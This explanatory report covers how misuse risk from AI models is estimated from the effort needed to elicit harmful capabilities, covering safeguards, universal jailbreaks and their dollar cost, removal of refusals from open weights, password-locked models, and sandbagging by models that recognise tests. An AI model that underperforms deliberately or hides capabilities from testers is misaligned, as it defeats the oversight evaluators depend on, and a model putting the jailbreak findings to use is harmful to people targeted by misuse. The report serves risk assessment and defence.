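# Estimating misuse risk from how easily an AI model's harmful capabilities can be elicited

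## Why the effort needed to misuse a model matters for risk

Misuse of an AI model means deliberately using it to do harm, such as breaking into computers, defrauding people, running covert propaganda or helping build a weapon. People who estimate misuse risk try to predict how much harm will follow if a developer releases a given model. That depends partly on what the model can do and partly on how hard a malicious user has to work to get the model to do it, since the companies that sell access to the most capable models also try to stop malicious users.

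Developers use *safeguards*, measures meant to keep users from getting harmful help from a model. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, cut off exchanges on forbidden subjects. Staff watch for signs of abuse and ban accounts. These measures mostly leave the model's harmful capabilities in place but make them harder to use.

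Suppose someone wants to shut down a ferry company's booking system in the week before a public holiday and demand money to restore it, and a commercially available model is good enough at finding software flaws to help. Evaluators call such a person or group a *threat actor*, and they usually sort threat actors by the skills and resources they already have. A novice can follow instructions but has never broken into a computer system. A skilled group, such as an extortion gang, has carried out similar attacks before and owns most of the tools. A state's intelligence service employs specialists and may want to stop the ferries for reasons other than money.

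*Elicitation* means getting a model to show a capability it has, by prompting, tools, repeated tries or further training. Testers do it before release to find out whether the model could break into something like the booking system at all. They often use a *helpful-only model*, a version that answers every request, because refusals would lower the scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model) reports that several of the biology scores came from a helpful-only version for this reason. Even then, testers may not bring out everything the model can do. The difference between what a test showed and what the model can do with the best possible elicitation is the *elicitation gap*, and nobody can measure it directly. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) ask how testers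 who conclude that a system cannot do something know that this is true. A better prompt, an extra tool or permission to retry might have brought the ability out.

An attacker, by contrast, has to elicit the same capability from the version on sale, with its safeguards on. To do that he needs a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A *universal jailbreak* can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies set the exact threshold differently. The attacker's *evasion cost* is the time, money, computation or skill he spends getting past the safeguards, and his *willingness to pay* is how much time or money he will spend before giving up. To learn the evasion cost in advance, developers use a *red team*, people or programs that attack the safeguards to test their strength.

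### Attempts, chances and damage

Most quantitative estimates of misuse risk start from one identity:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average damage per success

Elicitation enters through the middle term, and it enters twice. Some attackers would succeed without any AI. Call their chance *b*. Call the chance of an attacker who has the model's full help *c*. The difference between the two is the most *uplift* the model can give, uplift being the increase in an actor's chance of causing harm compared with what that actor could do without the model. Now let *g* be the share of attempts in which the attacker gets past the safeguards before losing patience. If everyone else falls back on their old methods, then

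chance that an attempt succeeds = b + g × (c − b)

What the model can do at its best sets *c*. What it costs an attacker to reach that sets *g*.

The following figures for the ferry case are made up. Criminals make 200 attempts a year on companies of this sort, and each success does $2 million of damage. Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed, and with a fully helpful model 5% would. The expected harm is therefore $4 million a year without the model and $20 million with the model and no safeguards. If safeguards limit the model's help to a quarter of attackers, the overall chance of success is 2% and the expected harm is $8 million a year, half of it due to the model.

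An error in either quantity can make the estimate badly wrong. If testers elicit the model's capabilities poorly and put *c* at 3%, they will attribute $2 million a year to the model when the true figure is $4 million. If someone then publishes a universal jailbreak and 90% of attackers get the help they want, the total rises to $18.4 million, even though the model is no more capable than before.

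The formula simplifies in several ways. Attackers may get partial help rather than full help. A jailbroken model may give worse answers than a helpful-only one, which researchers call the *jailbreak tax*, so the *c* that testers measure can be higher than the one an attacker gets. The number of attempts also changes, because more people try a crime when it becomes easy. A fuller uplift model includes how much effort different attackers will spend, but elicitation still enters in the same two places.

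### Effort as a measure of security

Security engineers have long faced this problem with locks and ciphers. A burglar with enough time can open almost any safe, so a sensible buyer asks how many minutes it would withstand someone with good tools and how often a guard checks on it. Similarly, anyone who could try every possible key could break many of the ciphers in daily use, but these ciphers count as secure because trying every key would take too long. The effort needed to break a protection is called its *work factor*. On this view, a protection is good enough when its work factor exceeds the effort any likely attacker is willing to make.

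The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* applies the same reasoning. It summarizes a worked example that the Institute, a British government body, wrote with outside researchers. In the example, a hypothetical developer has a red team test its safeguards and estimates how much effort malicious users would need to evade them. Testing everything at once is often impractical, so the developer tests the components separately and combines the results into an overall estimate of how far the safeguards slow attackers down. The developer then enters this estimate into a risk model, along with capability test results and assumptions about who the attackers are, to produce a risk estimate it can compare with a limit set beforehand.

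The analogy with safes is imperfect, mainly because attackers can share a way around a model's safeguards. A burglar who spends a night opening one safe still has to open the next, but someone who spends a month finding a universal jailbreak can post it online, and everyone else then needs only the time it takes to copy some text. A developer that learns of the jailbreak can also change its classifiers for all users at once, while a safe-maker can't do the same for safes it has already sold. A work factor for an AI model therefore describes the model only at the time of measurement. The AI Security Institute expects new evasion methods to appear during deployment and more people to look for them. In its example, the developer keeps measuring, either through continued testing or by paying outsiders to report jailbreaks.

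### Two models that both score 100%

Red-teaming studies most often report the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack succeeds. ASR is a poor estimate of risk.

Suppose a red team puts 50 harmful requests to each of two models and allows itself up to ten tries per request. Model A complies with every request on the first try, while Model B complies with every request only on the tenth. Both have an ASR of 100% per request, but per attempt, A's rate is 100% (50 successes in 50 tries) and B's is 10% (50 in 500). The per-request rate also depends heavily on how many tries the red team allows. If it had stopped at five, it would have reported 100% for A and 0% for B.

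The difference between A and B is large for the ferry company, though it doesn't show in their scores, which are both 100%. Suppose each try takes an hour and the novice gives up after three. He gets help only from A, while the gang, which is willing to spend two working days, gets help from both. If the developer bans an account after five blocked tries, an attacker using B also needs a second account to finish, and opening it exposes him a little more.

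The reason B produced the harmful behaviour on the tenth try also matters. The attacker may have improved his wording after each failure, or he may have sent the same text ten times and succeeded once by chance, because models' output is partly random. The *elicitation probability* is the chance that one fixed input produces the harmful behaviour on a single try. It matters much more to an attacker who can automate his tries than to one who types them by hand.

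Goldstein and Sastry make a related distinction between plausibility, which is whether a system can do a harmful thing even once, and performance, which is how well it does it. Performance includes quality, robustness, cost-effectiveness and improvement over other methods. An attack success rate (ASR) alone is closer to a measure of plausibility. It shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how much effort that takes or whether the attacker gets anything he could not have found elsewhere.

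### Who is trying

Goldstein and Sastry argue that the likelihood of misuse depends on both the model and the threat actors' skills, resources and intentions, which are hard to determine. Using a single *b*, *c* and *g* for all attackers was therefore a simplification. A proper estimate calculates the product for each kind of actor and adds the results.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a ladder and a gate to illustrate why the actors differ so much. The harmful outcome lies behind the gate, and an actor reaches it by climbing a ladder whose rungs are resources such as expertise, money, materials and access. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and AI can add some of the missing ones. The gate's height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

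The attack in the ferry case has four steps: find a flaw, get in, disable the system, and collect the money. The number of steps between an actor's starting point and the harmful result is the *path length*, which depends on what one counts as a step. The model might help the novice complete the first three steps but leave him without a safe way to take a payment. The intelligence service could already complete all four, so the model saves it some time. The gang may gain the most if it lacked only the flaw. It will also put more effort into evading safeguards than the novice will, so safeguards that stop novices could leave much of the expected harm in place.

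Evidence from biology shows that a model can help people with one step of a task without making them measurably more likely to complete the whole task. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants had to do the work in a laboratory, and mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed the several stages. Models now on sale are much more capable, so the second result may not hold for them. Still, it shows why a high score on a written task needs discounting before it is used as *c* in the formula.

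The remaining stage of Goldstein and Sastry's framework is observed use, meaning what actors do with a system, and there is now some evidence of it too. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic said in September that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". These people already had scientific training. But such cases become public only when a developer notices them, and people with something to hide try to avoid detection, so the known cases are a weak basis for estimating how many attempts there are.

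### Capability thresholds in late 2026

When models could offer little beyond a web search, *c* was close to *b*, and the strength of the safeguards hardly mattered to this kind of estimate. Developers no longer describe their models that way. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. It did so under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. In September 2026 it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the next level up, for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. Two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and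 GPT-6.2 Sol, followed in November. OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons of catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Three weeks earlier, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1,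 and that it had assumed those models did out of caution. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the company's newest model, Mythos 5.2, falls short of CB-2, but he is less sure that the present tests would give warning before a later model reaches that threshold.

Once a developer assumes that a model has the capability, its case for releasing the model has to rest largely on *g*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company can offer Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A user who could easily jailbreak Fable would therefore have something close to Mythos, minus any capability lost to the jailbreak tax.

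Safeguards this strong also block some harmless requests from honest users. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity while it works on how often its classifiers block such requests. It also reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How reassuring this is depends on how long and how skilfully people had looked for one.

Outside testers have begun to measure a model's capabilities and safeguards together. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested versions of one OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on, including a version with no biological safeguards. The model's biological capabilities had not jumped, but with the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one hazardous benchmark, which earlier models had refused. After SecureBio reported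 this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the lapse would have helped only an attacker who had already found a way past the classifiers.

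## Finding the most a model can do

In the ferry case, testers who elicited the model poorly estimated an attacker's chance of success with its full help at 3% instead of 5%, so they would also underestimate the value of safeguards. Safeguards that keep the model's help from three quarters of attackers prevent $12 million of harm a year, but the testers would estimate only $6 million. The developer may then choose weaker safeguards than it needs.

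These mistakes are mostly underestimates, because a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the ability. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words like a professional, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. To show that a model lacks a capability, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and nobody can try them all.

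Elicitation can also lead testers to overestimate what a model can do. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that elicitation can overfit. Testers who keep adjusting their method to one set of questions may get a score that the model would not reach on others. But most work on elicitation is about scores that are too low.

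### Prompts, tools and computation

Rewriting the prompt takes a tester hours or days, which makes it the quickest way to raise a score. Small differences in wording can matter. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A prompt that suits one model may work poorly on another, so testers who want to find the most each model can do have to adapt the prompt to each. This makes the scores harder to compare, but the International Network accepts that when the aim is to learn what a model can do, provided the grading stays the same.

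Tools and scaffolding take more work. A *scaffold* is a program around the model that lets it run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured how much such additions helped GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks. Its simplest agent, which could only run code and shell commands, completed 30% of the tasks, give or take 6 points. METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best. Together, these changes raised the score to 38%, a difference small enough to be chance. Two ready-made open-source agents running on the same model did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a tester who chooses the wrong scaffold can lose performance without knowing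 it.

Of the ways to try to get more out of a model, the easiest to buy is more computation per task. METR allowed its agents 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, at least ten times what it thought an efficient solution needed. The agents' scores had levelled off by that point. In its example evaluation protocol, METR (2024) sets minimum spending on computation at twice the cost of human labour on the task, or $1,600 for a job that takes a $100-an-hour specialist eight hours.

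Extra computation does not always help. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had several copies of a model answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer. Adding more copies brought no further improvement on either of the two tests they tried. But when a model is allowed several tries and any success counts, the chance of at least one success rises with the number of tries.

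The 8-point gain is a poor guide to what tools and computation add now, because GPT-4 is several generations old and METR's tasks were easy by today's standards. METR also expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

### Helpful-only versions and further training

Refusals can hide a capability completely. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI studied gpt-oss, which the company was about to release for anyone to download. On one set of long written questions about biology, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the model scored above the human expert baseline. Removing the refusals took one additional stage of training and some mild tuning. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and performance on a general science benchmark stayed about the same. This is modest work for a developer, who can then use the same helpful-only version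 for tests in every domain.

Training can also improve the performance itself. The largest gain in METR's GPT-4 study came from OpenAI's work on the model after its initial training, which raised a simple agent's score from 5% to 30%. METR's best agent gained about as much from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. A tester who examines a model before this stage will therefore badly underestimate it. However, METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the earlier version and thought more effort would have narrowed the gap.

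*Fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on a chosen kind of material, requires access that outside testers often lack. METR could use only OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and thought that full access to the model might have produced substantially better results. METR designed its protocol, including elicitation, for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month.

### Hiding a capability and trying to recover it

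Researchers can create an elicitation gap of known size by hiding a capability in a model on purpose and then trying to recover it. The result is usually a share of the gap:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − suppressed score) ÷ (unlocked score − suppressed score)

Greenblatt and colleagues did this with *password-locked models*. They trained a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) imitated the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to get the good answers back without the password.

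Fine-tuning needed very little data to recover most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because each one carries less information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When trained on a weaker model's answers, the locked model outperformed the weaker model but didn't regain its full performance, however many examples it saw. This could be a problem for testers of very capable models, since people can't write good demonstrations of work they are unable to do. Training the model by trial and error and rewarding its good answers still recovered most of the performance in many cases, provided the testers could recognise a good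 answer and the model already produced some reasonable ones.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models and on *circuit-broken* ones, which are trained further to divert their internal activity away from the hidden capability. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden capabilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering the model by adding a fixed quantity to its internal activity failed.

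Le and colleagues thought the steering had failed because it used the wrong operation. They recorded a model's internal activity while it answered honestly and while it underperformed, and worked out the direction in which the two differed. They then set the activity along that direction to its honest value at a few selected layers. This recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap in eleven password-locked models, as much as fine-tuning did, without retraining. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. On models that Hofstätter's group had released, the method recovered 99% and 94% in two versions of one model but only 44% in another. It did not restore coherent answers in circuit-broken models.

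Another method switches off some of a model's *attention heads*, the components that relate parts of a text to one another. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four models 400 general-knowledge questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer incorrectly. When the models underperformed, heads that had been closely connected became less so. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections restored more of the models' performance than switching off randomly chosen heads did on average, though the size of the gain varied by model. When the models were told to answer correctly, the intervention lowered their performance by at most 1.25 percentage points.

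These results are encouraging for testers who have access to a model's internals and already know when it is being honest. Both 2026 methods start from examples of honest and dishonest behaviour by the same model. A tester who suspects that a model is hiding a capability, but has never seen it do better, has no honest examples. The tester can't use examples from another case either because, as Le and colleagues found, suppression by prompt, by fine-tuning and by trial-and-error training each had its own direction.

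### Models that recognise tests

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance in a test. Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds, since a sandbagging model has the capability and would show it in other circumstances. Someone may have trained or instructed the model to sandbag, as in the experiments above. A company could have a motive to do this, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. A model may also sandbag unprompted, because of goals or habits it picked up in training, and researchers have produced this in controlled settings.

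Sandbagging would be worse for misuse risk than an ordinary failure to elicit a capability. When testers fail in the ordinary way, attackers may fail too. But if a model underperforms only when its input looks like a test, testers record a low score while attackers get the full capability.

To sandbag selectively, a model must be able to tell tests from real use, and recent models often can. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites tests that the AI Security Institute ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The drop in disclosure matters more to testers than the rise in recognition, because many look for signs of test awareness in what the model writes.

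The 80% figure shows only that the model could have underperformed, because a model can recognise a test without underperforming in it. The rate of false alarms also matters, since a model that took every conversation for a test would score 100%. Still, Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned in May that evaluation awareness could undermine the assessments that European law requires unless developers address it.

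### When the attacker has the weights

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer can't ban accounts there or keep classifiers switched on, and anyone with the skill can train the model to stop refusing. The evasion cost is then the cost of fine-tuning, and *g* in the formula (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets past the safeguards) approaches 1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the ceiling.

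How much an attacker must spend depends greatly on their goal. Removing refusals is cheap, and only one person has to do it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so a novice needs only to download one. Raising a model's dangerous capabilities beyond what it had at release costs far more. For their worst case, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then played the role of this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss perform as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

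The retrained model improved on many biology tests but still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored lower than o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. In tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, with web browsing. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either domain even after this training, and this result contributed to the decision to release it.

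The study also compared gpt-oss with existing open models and found that, on most biology tests, one of them scored at or near its level before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained those models, so they probably understated what an attacker could already do and overstated what gpt-oss would add. The study could also understate the risk from gpt-oss, because it measured only what its methods could reach in 2025. Training methods are improving, and OpenAI can't recall the weights.

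Developers can also try to limit what a model can do by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology material for gpt-oss, with no substantial effect on the biology scores. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered much more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without text that could help with biological weapons. They measured the protection by how much retraining the filtered models resisted, which was up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that much training takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single modern data-centre chip can do in under a day, so an attacker's main obstacle would be finding the text. The filtered models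 could also still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool.

If a model's weights are public, further training can raise its score above the level measured after filtering. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a developer removes cyberattack material from a model's training data and its score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone could retrain the model, so a risk estimate would need to account for how much training it takes to get back to 90%.

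### What the European code and METR ask for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Companies that sign it commit to using at least state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk that testers under-elicit a model's capabilities or that the model deceives them, including by sandbagging. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the scenario they are assessing, and must give the model tools like those it will have once it is in use.

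Testing teams should receive the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computation for long and repeated runs, and enough time. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. Its definitions for security against theft describe a serious criminal group as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A testing team with only 20 business days would struggle to match attackers who put that much work into elicitation.

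Companies differ in how they meet such requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practice of eight developers with the code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reports that Anthropic used flexible token limits in its cybersecurity tests and measured success within five tries in some of its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

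METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) advise testers on how to handle a model's failures, based on how easily someone could fix them. *Spurious* failures, such as refusals or a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that works everywhere, so testers should correct them even during the final test or count the run as a success. *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Testers should try to reduce these on a separate set of practice tasks and leave any that appear in the final test uncorrected. *Trade-offs* lie in between. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on one task but avoid a serious mistake on another. Testers may treat these as either spurious or real, provided they have made a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice tasks.

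Separating real failures from spurious ones takes judgement, and METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that testers will overestimate a model if they class real failures as spurious. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not run a full evaluation this way when it published them.

A good result also goes out of date. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the European code, has developers run lighter tests each time the effective computation behind a model doubles and before they give it new tools. It also has them fully assess their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions.

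### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators have to stop at some point and argue that more effort would not have found much more. In METR's protocol, the test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the score. Under its guidelines, testers may finish the practice stage once they have fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type. They may also finish if they have dealt with the five most important causes of failure and new ones keep appearing. That second condition limits the work, but if new failures keep appearing, the model may not have reached its ceiling. METR's staff met this problem with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. Small changes to the scaffold kept bringing substantial gains, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and the staff could not give a confident upper bound in the time they had.

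Another way to justify stopping is to compare the testers with the attackers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a red team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for terrorists acting alone. If the team is larger and more skilled than all such terrorists combined, they will probably fail to elicit anything the team could not. This comparison works best for a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and respond if the result changes. A developer can't use it to set a lasting limit for open weights, because no red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

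The comparison assumes that the model tries as hard for the testers as it would for the attackers. Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming: it can't work out how to sandbag, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. The first is much weaker evidence now that models recognise most tests. The other two require testers to know what score to expect, which is hardest for new and unusual capabilities.

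Testers can also train the model on tasks like those in the test to try to remove any sandbagging. This works only if the model also sandbags during training. For example, if ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between training and testing and the model sandbags on only one, that task might be in the test set, so training would not correct the sandbagging.

Testers also often rely on a plateau, where the score stops rising despite more effort. But a plateau may not be the most a model can do. When Le and colleagues moved one locked model's internal activity towards its honest value, accuracy stayed at the suppressed level for roughly the first half of the way and then rose steeply. A tester who stopped halfway might have concluded that the model could do no better. After a plateau, more of the same method, or a different one, may still raise the score.

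METR addresses the remaining doubt by adding a safety margin to the measured score and having the testers sign a statement. It says that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that they consider the margin sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score, and later measurements show whether the margin was wide enough.

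## The cost of a jailbreak in computation and money

Elicitation tests estimate *c*, an attacker's chance of success with the model's full help. To estimate *g*, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets past the safeguards, an evaluator needs to know how much it costs to get past them. Automated attacks are convenient for this, because the program that runs them can log what it spends on every query. The simplest estimate is then

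cost per success = average spending per target ÷ success rate

The cost of a successful jailbreak includes the money spent on targets, or harmful requests, where the attack fails. If a program spends an average of $3 on each of 100 targets and gets harmful answers to ten of them, it has spent $300 on ten successes. That is $30 per success, or the $3 average divided by the 10% success rate.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) used this estimate to compare defences for a small open model. Their defence trains the model to consider where a conversation is heading before it answers. In one test, an automated attacker had up to ten attempts at each request. The defence raised the average number of attempts per request from 3.5 to 8.0 and cut the success rate from 90.8% to 38.3%. The average number of attempts per success therefore rose more than fivefold, from 3.9 to 20.9. Attempts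 per request, which roughly doubled, understate this increase because they don't account for the lower success rate.

The same defence multiplied the cost per success by between 3.1 and 122 across seven other attacks, all of which spread a request over several turns of conversation. The top figure is fragile because it comes from an attack that succeeded on only two of 120 requests (1.7%). With one success instead of two, the multiplier would have roughly doubled, and with none it would have been infinite.

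The estimate also treats all requests as interchangeable. In the $30 example, the ten successes may have been easy requests and the other 90 impossible ones. If so, an attacker who needs an answer to one of the 90 can't buy it at any price.

### Risk as a function of computation

Some attacks also need much more arithmetic per query than others, which a success rate after a fixed number of queries does not show. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They count the operations used by the target model, any second model that helps the attacker, and the model that judges whether an answer is harmful.

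They use these counts to draw a *risk-compute curve*. Each point on it represents a query budget, the maximum number of queries the attacker may make per request. The vertical axis shows the empirical risk, which is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within that budget. The horizontal axis shows the average computation used per request within the budget. The attack stops when it succeeds, so raising the budget adds no computation for requests on which it has already succeeded. Suppose each query uses one unit of computation, and three of ten requests succeed on the first query and two more on the second. With a budget of one query, the risk is 30% and the average computation is 1 unit. With a budget of two, the risk is 50% and the average is 1.7 units, because three requests use one unit and seven use two.

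Two numbers summarise the curve. The *compute to 50% risk* is the average computation at the first budget where at least half the requests have succeeded, which is 1.7 units in the example. It is infinite if the attack never reaches 50%. *Average efficiency* is meant to show how much risk an attacker gains per unit of computation over the whole curve. Ehghaghi and colleagues define it as the area under the curve divided by the largest average computation, but their published values, in risk per trillion operations, can be reproduced only by dividing by that computation twice.

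The experiments covered ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and allowed budgets of up to ten queries. They used three kinds of attack: ready-made templates, revision of the request by a second model, and a mathematical search that requires the target's weights. The main set had 200 requests, and each combination was run ten times.

One comparison covered successive stages in the training of a single model, Tulu 3. The starting model had learned only to continue text. Its developers then trained it on examples of good answers, next on preferences between pairs of answers, and last on problems with checkable solutions. The figures are the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations.

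| Stage of training | Templates | Revision by a second model | Search using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| After example answers | 52.4 | never reached | never reached |
| After preferences | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| After checkable problems | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

Each training stage after the first made the model easier to attack. Template attacks succeeded within ten queries 50% of the time after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the later training data contained few attacks and that the rewards did little to reinforce careful refusals. A developer that measures the effort needed to jailbreak an intermediate version could therefore overestimate the effort needed for the version it sells.

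Going from the 0.5-billion-parameter version of one model to the 7-billion-parameter version raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk twentyfold for the search but only 2.8-fold for templates. Templates still succeeded on 94% of requests against the larger version. An attacker who can choose will use them, so the twentyfold increase is a poor estimate of the extra compute he would need.

The computation needed also varied by subject. In a model with extra safety training, the compute needed to reach 50% risk with template attacks differed about fivefold between harassment, which took the most, and cybercrime, which took the least. For cybercrime and for chemical and biological weapons, attacks even produced more risk per unit of computation than they did against the same model without the extra training. A risk estimate for cyberattacks therefore needs the cybercrime figure rather than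 an average over all categories. The fivefold difference comes from one model and one type of attack, so other models may differ.

None of these models was expensive to attack in absolute terms. The search took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or roughly one to three minutes per request. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, three minutes cost ten cents. The curves are useful for comparing attacks and models, but they leave out the attacker's labour. Commercial models are also much larger, and their providers hide the weights and charge for every query.

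### A price for four commercial models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has estimated the dollar cost of jailbreaking commercial models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from July 2026 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from blocks that tend to work.

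The test used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every candidate jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so each candidate first faced eight requests per domain and went forward only in domains where it succeeded on at least four. It then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. Timm and colleagues call a candidate that passes this last stage in any domain a universal jailbreak.

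| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Average cost of each | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | about $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | about $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

The average cost applies the simple estimate to universal jailbreaks, dividing total spending by the number found. By these figures, the random search cost roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

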